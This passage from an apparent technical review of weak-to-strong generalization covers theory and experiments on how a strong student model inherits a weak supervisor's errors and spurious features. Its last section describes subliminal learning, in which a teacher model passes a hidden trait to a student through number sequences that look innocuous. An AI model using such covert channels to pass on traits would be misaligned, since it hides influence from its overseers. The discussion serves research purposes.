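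Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyze how much early stopping can achieve. Their networks have one hidden layer of fixed random features, and only the output weights are trained. The supervisor has limited width but learns from unlimited true labels, so all of its error comes from its size. The student is infinitely wide, and without early stopping it reproduces the supervisor.

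As the student trains, it makes fewer errors from undertraining but copies more of the errors caused by the supervisor's particular random features. The best stopping time balances these two kinds of error. For a target made of patterns of a single complexity, the student's risk can be of the order of the square of the supervisor's. For example, if the supervisor's risk is 1% of the target's squared size, the student's can be of the order of 0.01%. Oliveira and Paquette also prove that no stopping time can do better than the square. When the target mixes simple and complex patterns, the improvement can be smaller because the best stopping time differs between them. Oliveira and Paquette derive these results for formulas that approximate the networks' errors and closely match their simulations.

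Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, study linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time. They rank the directions in the student's representation by how much the representation varies along each. After a given amount of training, the student has learned the directions with the most variation and very little along the rest. It inherits the supervisor's error in full along the directions it has learned, while the error along the others is heavily damped. With more training, the student learns more directions and inherits the supervisor's error along those too. In their simulations, the student performed best partway through training.

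Wu and colleagues also identify an error that neither more pseudolabels nor better training can remove. Suppose the correct output is c + 0.5d, where d is a second useful feature, independent of the others, that the supervisor cannot represent. The pseudolabels then contain no information about d, so a student that starts from zero puts no weight on it, even if the student can represent d. This adds 0.25 to the student's risk. They call such gaps blind spots.

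The proof that the student beats its supervisor assumes that both models can represent the whole task, which excludes blind spots, and that the task involves only a few leading directions. The supervisor's remaining errors come from the randomness of its training data and spread over many directions, most of which the student barely learns. These conditions favor the student, but a shared preference for grass would put a large error in one leading direction, where the student would inherit all of it.

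A student that trains to completion can also filter out errors if it has a limited number of pseudolabels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes linear regression without early stopping or penalties, in which both models can represent the same functions. The student outperforms the supervisor only when it has enough pseudolabels to learn the target but not so many that it inherits the supervisor's noise. When the student has more random features than the supervisor, how much of the supervisor's error it filters out depends on whichever is scarcer, pseudolabels or the student's features, and adding more of the other only reduces estimation noise.

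Collecting more pseudolabels therefore does not always help the student, although more data usually helps. But a small set does not protect the student from every error. If the supervisor misuses a feature that appears in every photograph, the student needs only a modest number of pseudolabels to learn the same misuse.

### Students that change their features

Full fine-tuning changes a model's features as well as the weights on them, so a student may come to represent something more clearly than it did at first. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that this can help on artificial images. Each image has two patches that carry signals about the label and one patch of noise. Some images contain only easy signals, some only hard ones, and some both. The supervisor is a linear network that can learn the easy signals but is right only half the time on images with hard signals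 alone. The student is a nonlinear network that could learn both.

The images with both kinds of signal are essential because the supervisor labels them correctly using the easy signal, and the student can learn from these labels what the hard signal means. The student can then correctly classify images with only hard signals, which the supervisor often mislabels. With abundant data, the student reaches almost zero test error while still failing to fit many of the wrong pseudolabels. When Oh and colleagues continued training until the student fitted all of them, its test error rose back to nearly the supervisor's.

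The same mechanism could teach a student about animals from correctly labeled cows on grass. But the easy signals in this model are always correct, and the supervisor's errors on the hard images follow no pattern that the student can easily learn. Grass is an easy signal that is sometimes wrong, and the supervisor's errors follow it, so the proof does not cover this case.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the correct score is a sum of contributions from different tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input. The student knows from pretraining a smaller space that contains the right direction for its task, and it uses the supervisor's outputs to find that direction. The number of examples it needs depends on the size of the smaller space, not the size of the whole input, so it needs far fewer than it would without pretraining.

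The student's guaranteed accuracy still has a limit, which depends on how badly the supervisor approximates the task, how far the supervisor's features are from the right direction, and how many training inputs fall outside the task. The proof also requires the supervisor's features to be close to the right direction. A supervisor that has mostly learned the background does not meet this condition, even if its labels are usually correct.

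Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put the pretrained starting point at the center of their theory. The correct output depends on a single direction in the data, and pretraining starts the student near the direction along which the data varies most. If this is close enough to the correct direction, training on pseudolabels pulls the student closer still. The pull towards the truth is at least:

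μ × d² − φ × d

Here d is the student's distance from the correct direction, μ measures how strongly true labels would pull the student toward that direction, and φ bounds the supervisor's systematic bias. The expression is positive when d is greater than φ / μ. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, the theory guarantees progress until the distance is about 0.2. The student therefore improves at first and then stalls at a distance set by the supervisor's bias, which more training does not remove.

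A student that starts from random weights learns essentially nothing in this setting, even from true labels, because its starting direction is almost unrelated to the correct one. How close a pretrained student has to start is less certain. For three common types of network, the proof guarantees success only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, but in simulations students succeeded when they started up to about 50 degrees away.

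Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) from the Pythia and OLMo families of language models. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors. Gains appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining, and were larger for models that encoded concepts more clearly as directions in their internal representations. This is good evidence that weak-to-strong gains in language models depend on pretraining, but it does not show that pretraining generally favors core features. In the theory, the student benefits only if the most prominent direction in its pretraining data is close to the correct one. If that direction is the background instead, the student may start outside the region where training on the pseudolabels moves it towards the correct direction.

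## When supervisor and student encode the same spurious feature

Liu and colleagues model weak-to-strong training on data with a minority group. The supervisor and the student each have their own encoding of the misleading feature, and a matrix Ξ measures how similar the two encodings are. Earlier work solved the case without a minority group, and that simpler result explains half of the final formula.

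### Noise that the student inherits

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study tasks that both models could solve almost perfectly. The supervisor still makes mistakes because it trains on a limited number of examples and partly fits the random noise in their labels. How much noise it fits depends on its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in its representation that it needs for the task. Dong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger pretrained language models have lower intrinsic dimensions, so the larger student will often need fewer directions than its supervisor.

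Let w be the supervisor's intrinsic dimension and s the student's. Their overlap, o, is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles and equals the smaller of w and s if one set contains the other. With N pseudolabels, label noise of variance σ² and normally distributed features, the errors caused by noise are:

supervisor's error = σ² × w / (n − w − 1)

student's error = σ² × [o + (s / N) × (w − o)] / (n − w − 1)

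The student copies the supervisor's error in full along the directions they share, and more pseudolabels do not help. The supervisor's error along its other directions acts like random label noise for the student, so it averages out as the number of pseudolabels grows. Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's make. A supervisor that uses the car's overall design makes mistakes that depend on the design, but those mistakes follow no pattern for a student that uses the logo.

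In their simulations, w was 200 and s was 100. With 1,000 pseudolabels, the formula gives the student 15% of the supervisor's noise error at an overlap of 10 and 51% at an overlap of 90. The simulated errors closely followed the theory. At an overlap of 90, the student still beat its supervisor, but it did worse than the same large model trained directly on the supervisor's few labeled examples. When the researchers made the label noise very small, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor at all.

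Their evidence from real models is weaker. When estimating people's ages from photographs, a CLIP student recovered more of the gap when its estimated overlap with the supervisor was a smaller part of the supervisor's intrinsic dimension. But the researchers varied the overlap by swapping supervisors, which changes other things too. The overlap estimate is also doubtful. The models describe an image with different numbers of features, so Dong and colleagues linked the two representations through a random matrix, which scrambles any real correspondence between their directions. All five reported overlaps are within 0.3 of s × w / D, where D is the number of features in the smaller representation. For the ResNet-50 supervisor, for example, that expression gives 301.1 and the reported overlap is 301.06. The estimates therefore seem to reflect only the sizes of the representations, not how similar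 they are.

### Core features and group features

In Liu and colleagues' model, the core feature is a list of d numbers describing the animal, and the correct output is a weighted sum of those numbers. The group feature is a shorter list indicating whether the background is typical for that animal. Its average differs between the majority and minority groups, and it varies randomly within each group with variance τ². The core and group features are independent.

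A model can work out the background by combining the core feature, which animal is shown, with the group feature, whether the background is typical for that animal. If a cow is scored as +1 and a camel as −1, and a typical background as +1 and an atypical one as −1, the product is +1 for either animal on grass and −1 for either on sand. A model that gives weight to this product is relying on the background.

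Each model represents the core feature (the animal) both by itself and multiplied by the model's own encoding of the group feature (the background). The correct weight on every product is zero. The supervisor encodes the group feature with p₁ − 1 numbers and the student with p₂ − 1, where p₂ is no larger than p₁. The student therefore has no more of these products than the supervisor, and has fewer when p₂ is smaller than p₁.

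Liu and colleagues justify this assumption by supposing that a strong model has learned the natural habitats of cows and camels in pretraining, so it can encode "typical" simply, while a weaker model would need a more complicated method, such as counting. This is plausible, but knowing the habitats could also make the strong model more likely to rely on grass as a cue. The assumption is about how compactly the student encodes typicality, not how strongly it relies on the animal.

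The matrix Ξ = A₁ᵀA₂ compares the two encodings. The columns of A₁ are the directions of the group feature that the supervisor encodes, and the columns of A₂ are those that the student encodes. Each entry of Ξ is the cosine of the angle between one of the supervisor's directions and one of the student's. The sum of the squared entries, ‖Ξ‖², is 0 when the encodings are unrelated and p₂ − 1 when the supervisor encodes everything about the group feature that the student does.

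### The two risk formulas

Let ℓ be the minority share in the supervisor's labeled data, u the share in the pool of photographs it labels for the student, and t the share in the test set. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the differences between the two groups' averages in the supervisor's and the student's encodings. The formulas hold in the limit where d, n and N all grow in proportion. The supervisor's risk is:

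supervisor's risk = (σ²d / n) × [p₁ + (t − ℓ)² × ‖μ₁‖² / τ²]

The first term in the brackets comes from label noise and grows with the number of products the supervisor can use. The second comes from the spurious correlation. It grows with the mismatch between training and test data and with how sharply the supervisor's encoding separates the groups. With many pseudolabels, the student's risk is:

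student's risk = (σ²d / n) × [1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(u − ℓ)μ₁ + (t − u)Ξμ₂‖² / τ²]

Here 1 + ‖Ξ‖² is the label-noise term, which plays the same role as the overlap in the earlier result. The last is the spurious-feature term. Another term shrinks towards zero as the number of pseudolabels grows relative to d.

To see where the spurious term comes from, suppose the supervisor encodes the group feature as a single number a. Because of label noise, it gives a small random weight e to the product of the animal feature and a. It then adjusts its weight on the animal feature so that the effect cancels on average over its training data. The remaining error is e × (a − the average of a in that data), multiplied by the animal feature. If the test data contains more minority photographs, a is higher on average, so the effect no longer cancels and the risk increases.

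A student with an unrelated encoding cannot represent a, so at best it treats a as a constant equal to its average in the pool. If the pool has the same minority share as the supervisor's data, a has the same average in both and the error disappears. Otherwise, part of the error ends up in the student's weight on the animal, which affects every photograph.

### Three cases

Suppose the supervisor's labeled data has a minority share of 0.1, its squared group separation ‖μ₁‖² is 10, and τ² is 1. The supervisor's spurious term on a balanced test set is then 0.4² × 10 = 1.6. The table gives this term for the supervisor and three students, on a balanced test set and on each group alone.

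| Model | Balanced test | Minority only | Majority only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1.6 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| Student, unrelated encoding, pool share 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student, identical encoding, any pool share | 1.6 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| Student, unrelated encoding, balanced pool | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In the first case, the student avoids the supervisor's spurious error entirely, without corrected labels or balanced data. With identical encodings, Ξμ₂ equals μ₁, so u drops out of the formula and changing the pool does not help. The label-noise terms are then equal too, and the student reproduces its supervisor. Partial similarity gives a result in between. If Ξμ₂ is half of μ₁, a pool share of 0.1 leaves a spurious term of 0.4 on the balanced test.

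The third case shows that dissimilar encodings are not enough. The pool matches the test set, which would normally help, but it no longer matches the data on which the supervisor's errors canceled. The student is now equally wrong on both groups, which makes it much better than its supervisor on the minority and much worse on the majority. Liu and colleagues make the same point in terms of fairness, noting that with unrelated encodings and enough pseudolabels, the difference in risk between the groups disappears, even if the overall risk remains high.

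Even with a spurious term of 1.6, the student can gain overall because it inherits much less noise. If p₁ is 5, the supervisor's bracket totals 6.6 and the third student's totals 2.6. Usually, the student does worse than its supervisor only if the pool is further from the test than the supervisor's data was. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the test is balanced, the encodings are unrelated, and the minority share is 0.4 for the supervisor and 0.1 for the pool. The student then does worse if the squared separation, in units of τ², exceeds 12.5 × (p₁ − 1), which is 50 when p₁ is 5.

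These numbers come from the published formulas, whose proof appears to contain a slip. It uses the square of the minority share instead of the share itself, which leaves out the extra variation from mixing the two groups. Correcting this raises the supervisor's term from 1.6 to about 1.7. The first case changes more, because two encodings with no direction in common are still correlated if both indicate the group. If the student separates the groups as sharply as its supervisor does, its term is about 0.6 instead of 0. If its squared separation is only 0.1, the term stays below 0.01. In the third case, the term is about 1.8 with the sharper separation and 0.9 with the weaker one. A student is therefore fully protected only if Ξ is zero and its encoding carries little information about which group a photograph belongs to.

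### What the simulations test

Liu and colleagues checked their formulas on artificial data with 2,048 core dimensions, and the measured gains matched the predicted ones. With dissimilar encodings, the gain was highest when the pool had about the same minority share as the supervisor's data. This was true for supervisors trained with minority shares of 0.1 and 0.5, and for tests on both the whole population and the minority. The best pool share moved away from the supervisor's when the student's encoding separated the groups more sharply, as the formula predicts. For example, if Ξμ₂ is a tenth of μ₁, the best share in the three-case setting is about 0.06 instead of 0.1.

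One simulation varied similarity by changing ‖Ξ‖² while holding the group separations fixed. The gain fell as similarity rose. However, the student's squared separation was only 0.1, a hundredth of the supervisor's. With that separation and a pool share of 0.1, raising similarity to its maximum would add at most 0.4² × 0.1 = 0.016 to the student's spurious term, but at least 1 to its label-noise term. The simulation therefore mostly confirms that similar students inherit more noise, which the earlier theory already predicted, and hardly tests whether they inherit more of the spurious error.

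### Tests with five image models

For more realistic tests, the researchers used five pretrained image models: ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE. They kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only a final layer. In each of the ten possible pairs, the weaker model was the supervisor. Besides Waterbirds, they used three datasets with other misleading associations. BFFHQ contains faces in which age and gender are correlated. In BG-COCO, which they built, cats mostly appear indoors and dogs outdoors. ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object, each shown on backgrounds taken from pictures of the same kind of object.

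In the first of two experiments, the supervisor learned from balanced data, while the minority share in the pool rose from zero towards one half. The theory predicts that the gain will rise as the pool becomes more like the supervisor's data. In the second, the supervisor learned from the original, skewed data and the pool went from equally skewed to balanced, so the gain should fall. The table shows how many pairs had a gain, measured by accuracy on a balanced test, that changed in the predicted direction.

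| Dataset | Minority share in the skewed data | Balanced supervisor: gain rose | Skewed supervisor: gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Worst-group accuracy, which the researchers report for every dataset except ImageNet-9, followed the prediction in 29 of 30 comparisons with a balanced supervisor and 22 of 30 with a skewed one. The result with a skewed supervisor is more surprising because balancing the data is a standard remedy for spurious correlations, yet it often reduces the student's advantage when such a supervisor provides the labels.

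These experiments vary only the group shares. The ten pairs probably differ in how similarly they encode the background, but Liu and colleagues do not measure Ξ for any of them or compare it with the gains. If the theory applies, identical encodings would give no gain with any pool, so the positive average gains show that not every pair encodes the background identically. They don't show that pairs with more similar encodings gain less.

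The skewed supervisor's results also have a simpler explanation. Suppose the supervisor is right on 95% of majority photographs and 60% of minority ones. It then mislabels about 7% of a pool with a minority share of 5%, but 22.5% of a balanced pool. A student trained on the balanced pool therefore gets more wrong labels, most of which follow the background. This would reduce the gain whether or not the two encodings were similar. As a remedy, the researchers retrained the student on the examples about which it was most confident. Those examples came almost exclusively from the majority and nearly all had correct pseudolabels, which is consistent with this explanation.

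Mismatched group shares are one kind of distribution shift, a change in the mix of data between stages. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, report that ordinary weak-to-strong training often leaves the student performing worse than its supervisors under such shifts. The risk of a mismatch is therefore not limited to these four datasets.

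### Limited data and lasting preferences

Lei, in *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, distinguishes two reasons a student might outperform its supervisor. The student may contain information the supervisor lacks, or it may make better use of limited data. Liu and colleagues' theory covers only the second reason. In their theory, both models can represent the correct answer exactly, and the supervisor misses it only because it has a limited number of noisy labels.

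Every leading term in the formulas is multiplied by σ²d / n, so the spurious feature adds less risk as the supervisor gets more labels. With σ² = 1 and d = 100, the supervisor's spurious term of 1.6 contributes 0.16 to its risk if it has 1,000 labels and 0.0016 if it has 100,000. Liu and colleagues prove that with unlimited labels the supervisor learns the correct function at any minority share, and that a student with unlimited pseudolabels from this supervisor does too. Removing the label noise would have the same effect.

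Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds model relied on backgrounds even though its labels were correct. Liu and colleagues' theory does not predict this failure, because both of its error terms are zero without label noise. The theory describes a supervisor that makes chance errors about the background, in a direction that would differ with another sample of labels, not one that consistently relies on the background.

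The theory also leaves out salience. It fits models by least squares without a penalty or early stopping, and rescaling a feature does not change the predictions of such a fit. If pretraining encoded the background three times as strongly, the student would learn the same function. Liu and colleagues expect that adding a penalty would not alter their main conclusions about spurious correlations, but it would make salience matter, as it does in Li and Cai's analysis. Two students with the same Ξ could then inherit very different amounts of the supervisor's error.

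In one part of their work, Zeinalpour and Najafi analyze the opposite situation. They give the supervisor unlimited data, so its remaining error comes only from what it cannot represent. However, they assume that everything the student should learn lies in the directions along which the data varies most, and they treat the rest as background. This excludes the troublesome case, in which the misleading feature is among the most prominent.

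Even so, a small calculation suggests that the pattern of the three cases does not depend on errors from limited data. Without its quirk, the supervisor from the earlier three-feature example always outputs 0.6c + 0.4s, where c is the animal and s is the background. Its risk on a balanced test is 0.32, however many labels it was trained on. A student that can represent only the animal learns 0.92c from a pool with a minority share of 0.1, because the background there usually agrees with the animal, and its risk is less than 0.01. From a balanced pool, it learns 0.6c and has a risk of 0.16. A student that can represent both features and trains to completion learns 0.6c + 0.4s from either pool, and its risk is 0.32.

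## Experiments on copied errors and on dissimilar supervisors

The theories above predict that a student copies the errors it can easily reproduce. Experiments with language models broadly support this. They provide much less clear evidence on whether a supervisor with different pretraining would pass on fewer errors, because similarity between models usually varies along with other factors.

### How much students copied

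Burns and colleagues measured how often a student gave the same answer as its supervisor on test questions. Agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means the student repeated some of the supervisor's errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they can both be right on at most 70%. The student therefore repeats the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions, which is a third of the supervisor's errors.

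When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its test accuracy often rose, then began to fall well before the end of its first pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues suggest that the student was learning to predict the supervisor's errors, not just memorizing individual labels. On the language tasks, stopping when test accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, but finding the peak requires true labels.

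Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did. This surprised the researchers, since larger models have more capacity to fit the pseudolabels. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

Another, simpler explanation is that larger students may just have known more of the answers. The language tasks had only two possible answers, so a student that disagrees with a wrong answer is automatically right. To isolate copying, one would have to subtract the errors the same student makes after training on true labels. If a student misses 40% of the questions its supervisor misses, but would have missed 15% of them after training on true labels, only the other 25% are due to the pseudolabels.

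### Changing the errors but not their number

In a second group of experiments, Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed which errors it made. The simplest used SciQ, a set of science questions. A model from the GPT-4 family turned each question into an internal representation, which is a long list of numbers. The supervisors and students were all linear classifiers. The supervisors used only the first part of the list and the students used more of it, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers.

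The researchers trained the students on three kinds of labels:

- With the supervisor's own labels, students improved very little on their supervisors and copied many of their errors.
- With true labels flipped at random to give the same accuracy, students became substantially more accurate than their labels.
- With one supervisor's labels plus random flips, students ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

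In the last case, the student removed the random noise but kept the supervisor's own errors. The projection theory predicts this result when the student can represent everything the supervisor uses. This case is also an extreme form of shared pretraining, because both classifiers use the same representation.

Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned whole models on several language datasets. For each dataset, they flipped enough true labels to match a weak model's error rate. In different versions, they flipped the labels of the longest examples, the shortest, those on which the student's ceiling model was least confident, those on which it was confidently right, or a random selection. PGR varied widely between versions even though the labels were equally accurate.

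The version that mislabels the longest examples is the closest to a planted spurious feature, since length has nothing to do with the right answer but predicts exactly which labels are wrong. Students learned these errors much faster than those of an ordinary weak model. When labels were flipped at random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, with a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match the pseudolabels just by repeating the answer in its prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, so the student did almost no better than its supervisor. Even with the confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards confident answers, PGR was only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

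This is strong evidence that ease of copying affects the gain, because the pseudolabels were the same with and without the added sentence. But the sentence is a much better cue than most spurious features. It matches every pseudolabel, which grass would do only if the supervisor relied entirely on backgrounds. So the test doesn't measure how much a student would copy when the cue is less obvious or less reliable.

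### Why human errors may be easier to copy

These results bear on the warning from Burns and colleagues that future models may copy human supervisors more than the students in their experiments copied weak models. Pretraining text contains many examples of human misconceptions and of what people find convincing, but probably few examples of how a small language model misclassifies a science question. A student might therefore already have a very good feature for a human supervisor's errors but none for a weak model's.

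The concern applies even if the human is as accurate as the weak model, because a few examples may be enough for the student to adopt a pattern of mistakes it already learned in pretraining.

Burns and colleagues give a second reason for caution, which they call pretraining leakage. The pretraining text probably also contained questions similar to those in their tasks, along with correct answers, which would have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. Future models may have to learn from people about questions that no human has ever answered correctly in writing. Pretraining would then help them less in finding the truth but would still help them reproduce human errors.

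They also ran an experiment with image models to avoid this leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier, and the students were linear classifiers trained on the features of two DINO models, which had learned from unlabeled images. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. A supervisor with quite different training can therefore produce gains. However, the experiment didn't include an equally accurate supervisor with more similar training, so it can't show whether the difference helped.

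### Similarity before training and the gain after it

Goel and colleagues tested whether students gain more from supervisors that make different mistakes. They paired each of four supervisors (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) and trained the 12 pairs on 15 binary language tasks. They used CAPA to measure each student's similarity to its supervisor before the student saw any pseudolabels.

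They defined the gain as the student's final accuracy minus its starting accuracy, which differs from the weak-to-strong gain used so far. They measured the starting accuracy after training a simple classifier on top of the student. The table gives the average accuracies over all 180 runs.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training on pseudolabels | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
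| Student after training on pseudolabels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

By their definition the average gain was 7.4 points, but the student ended only 3.3 points above its supervisor.

The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, so students tended to improve more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. But this could happen even if making different mistakes had no benefit. A student that starts a task at 50% accuracy by guessing at random has a similarity of about zero to any supervisor, as measured by CAPA, and can gain 30 points by catching up with a supervisor that is 80% accurate. On another task, the same student starts at 80%, is similar to its supervisor and has little left to gain. Comparing tasks like these would give a strong negative correlation, although the student improved only by learning from a more accurate model.

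To account for this, Goel and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between similarity and gain, controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. It was −0.35 and still statistically significant. Squaring it shows that similarity accounts for about 12% of the variation in gain that the accuracy gap doesn't predict.

### Which errors the training corrected

Goel and colleagues also examined which items the trained students answered correctly. They divided the test items into four groups, according to whether the supervisor and a copy of the student trained on true labels had each answered correctly. They did the same for the items on which the student had received pseudolabels. The table gives the trained student's accuracy in each group, averaged over the 12 pairs.

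| Who was right | New test items | Items with pseudolabels |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 97% | 98% |
| Only the student trained on true labels | 71.9% | 56% |
| Only the supervisor | 42.2% | 59% |
| Neither | 12% | 9% |

The 71.9% measures how often the student avoids the supervisor's errors when it is capable of the right answer. Since the supervisor was wrong on these items, Goel and colleagues attribute the student's correct answers to elicitation, meaning that training brought out an ability the student already had. On the remaining 28%, the student gave the same wrong answer as its supervisor. It matched 44% of the supervisor's errors on the items with pseudolabels, so some of that copying didn't carry over to new items.

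The 42.2% is the student's accuracy on items that only the supervisor could get right. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the supervisor passed on knowledge the student lacked, so copying can be useful as well as harmful. But some of these correct answers are probably due to chance. Fine-tuning a model on a different random half of the training data changes about 11% of its answers, and when an item has only two options, changing a wrong answer makes it correct.

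The same random variation between training runs is enough to explain the 12% in the last row. When both models were wrong, training on pseudolabels corrected hardly any more errors than ordinary retraining would have. These items matter most for shared spurious features, since neither the supervisor nor the student's own training favors the right answer. Some of them may also have faulty answer keys, which no training method should teach the student to match, so the 12% doesn't measure the effect of shared biases alone.

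### Related and unrelated pairs

The 12 pairs allow a comparison between pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families. Gemma, Qwen and Llama each provided one supervisor and one student, giving three pairs within a family and six across families. Each of these models counts equally in the within-family and cross-family averages, so a generally better supervisor or student doesn't distort the comparison. The fourth supervisor, Microsoft's Phi-2, had no student from its own family. The table averages the results that Goel and colleagues report for each pair on new test items.

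| Pairs | Only the student trained on true labels was right | Only the supervisor was right | Neither was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 72.6% | 41.3% | 12.8% |
| Different families | 72.8% | 40.7% | 12.1% |
| Phi-2 as supervisor | 69.3% | 46.2% | 11.8% |

Being in the same family made almost no difference. The students copied about 27% of the errors that only the supervisor made, whether or not the two models were related. But the percentages don't reflect how many items fell into each group. Related models could still share more errors, which would put more items in the last column, where training corrects very little. So the result is evidence against students copying a related supervisor more faithfully, but not against related models sharing more errors to begin with.

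EleutherAI's main experiment, with a Qwen supervisor and a Llama student, again had no related pair for comparison. The group did test an extreme form of relatedness by having a trained Llama student relabel its training data, then training a fresh copy of the same Llama model on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. That fits the idea that a model has little to learn from a copy of itself, but the new supervisor was also more accurate than the original, which left less room for improvement.

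### Why the correlation doesn't establish a cause

Goel and colleagues say that they have not established causation. Their similarity scores varied mostly between tasks, and within any one task the 12 pairs had about the same score. The correlation therefore mainly reflects differences between tasks, which vary in many ways besides model similarity.

Faulty answer keys are one such difference. When a task's key has many errors, good models will tend to have a higher CAPA on that task, and the gain will tend to be lower because even a better student is still marked wrong on those items. The errors would then cause both the high similarity and the low gain, and controlling for the accuracy gap wouldn't remove this confound.

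The choice of models may also have affected the result. Goel and colleagues dropped three smaller supervisors after finding that these made the student worse on some tasks. If any of the three were very different from their students, including them could have weakened the correlation, because they combined low similarity with no gain. The evidence is also less solid than 180 runs might suggest, because the runs cover only 15 tasks and runs on the same task tend to give similar results.

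Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making one model less similar to another without making it less capable, which is an open problem. A supervisor with different pretraining usually also differs in its accuracy, its confidence and the kinds of questions it gets wrong.

### Subliminal learning

The clearest evidence that relatedness affects what one model learns from another comes from a different kind of experiment. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pass on a trait through data that seemed to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

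1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student" on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student answers "cat" more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect with several OpenAI models and a Qwen model, but they failed to transfer traits between models with independent starting weights.

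They explained the effect by the models' shared starting weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the geometry. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is how far the teacher has moved along it. If a training step changes the student's weights by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by:

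‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

The first term is tiny for a small step, so the student moves closer to the teacher if its step points even slightly in the teacher's direction. With ε = 1, a step of length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.3 between the two directions, the change is 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers tends to produce such a step, and moving towards the teacher can also give the student the teacher's preference for cats. If the student starts from unrelated weights, the same direction in weight space may have nothing to do with cats.

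*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which parts of a shared origin matter. The experiments varied the starting weights, the order of the pretraining data and the pretraining corpus in small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. The controls were students trained on numbers from a model without the animal preference. The table gives the share of runs in which the student preferred the animal more than every control did, and the median increase in the animal's probability in those runs.

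| Family | What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia | Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo | Same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo | Starting weights, but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
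| OLMo | Corpus, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

Preferences transferred in every condition, but far more strongly within the same model. Sharing only one part of the origin had a much smaller effect. In OLMo, transfer was only slightly stronger between models with the same corpus but different starting weights than between models that shared neither. Preferences also transferred between models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo, though usually weakly.

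The advantage of a shared model depended on the training signal. In another set of experiments, where students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of a sample of its output, students from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. One preference, for bears, passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A typical weak-to-strong task has only two possible answers, so the weak supervisor's probabilities carry much less information, with one probability to learn per example.

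Part of the signal was also simpler than the theory of shared weights suggests. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher produced each number, then generated new sequences with the same frequencies but otherwise unrelated to the teacher's output. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the original same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of this addition and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also often required the same system prompt in training and testing. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the training prompt but only 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%. LoRA isn't always necessary,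 however, since Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training a student on numbers generated by a teacher often makes the student more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's exact trait.

### How this differs from learning a visible feature

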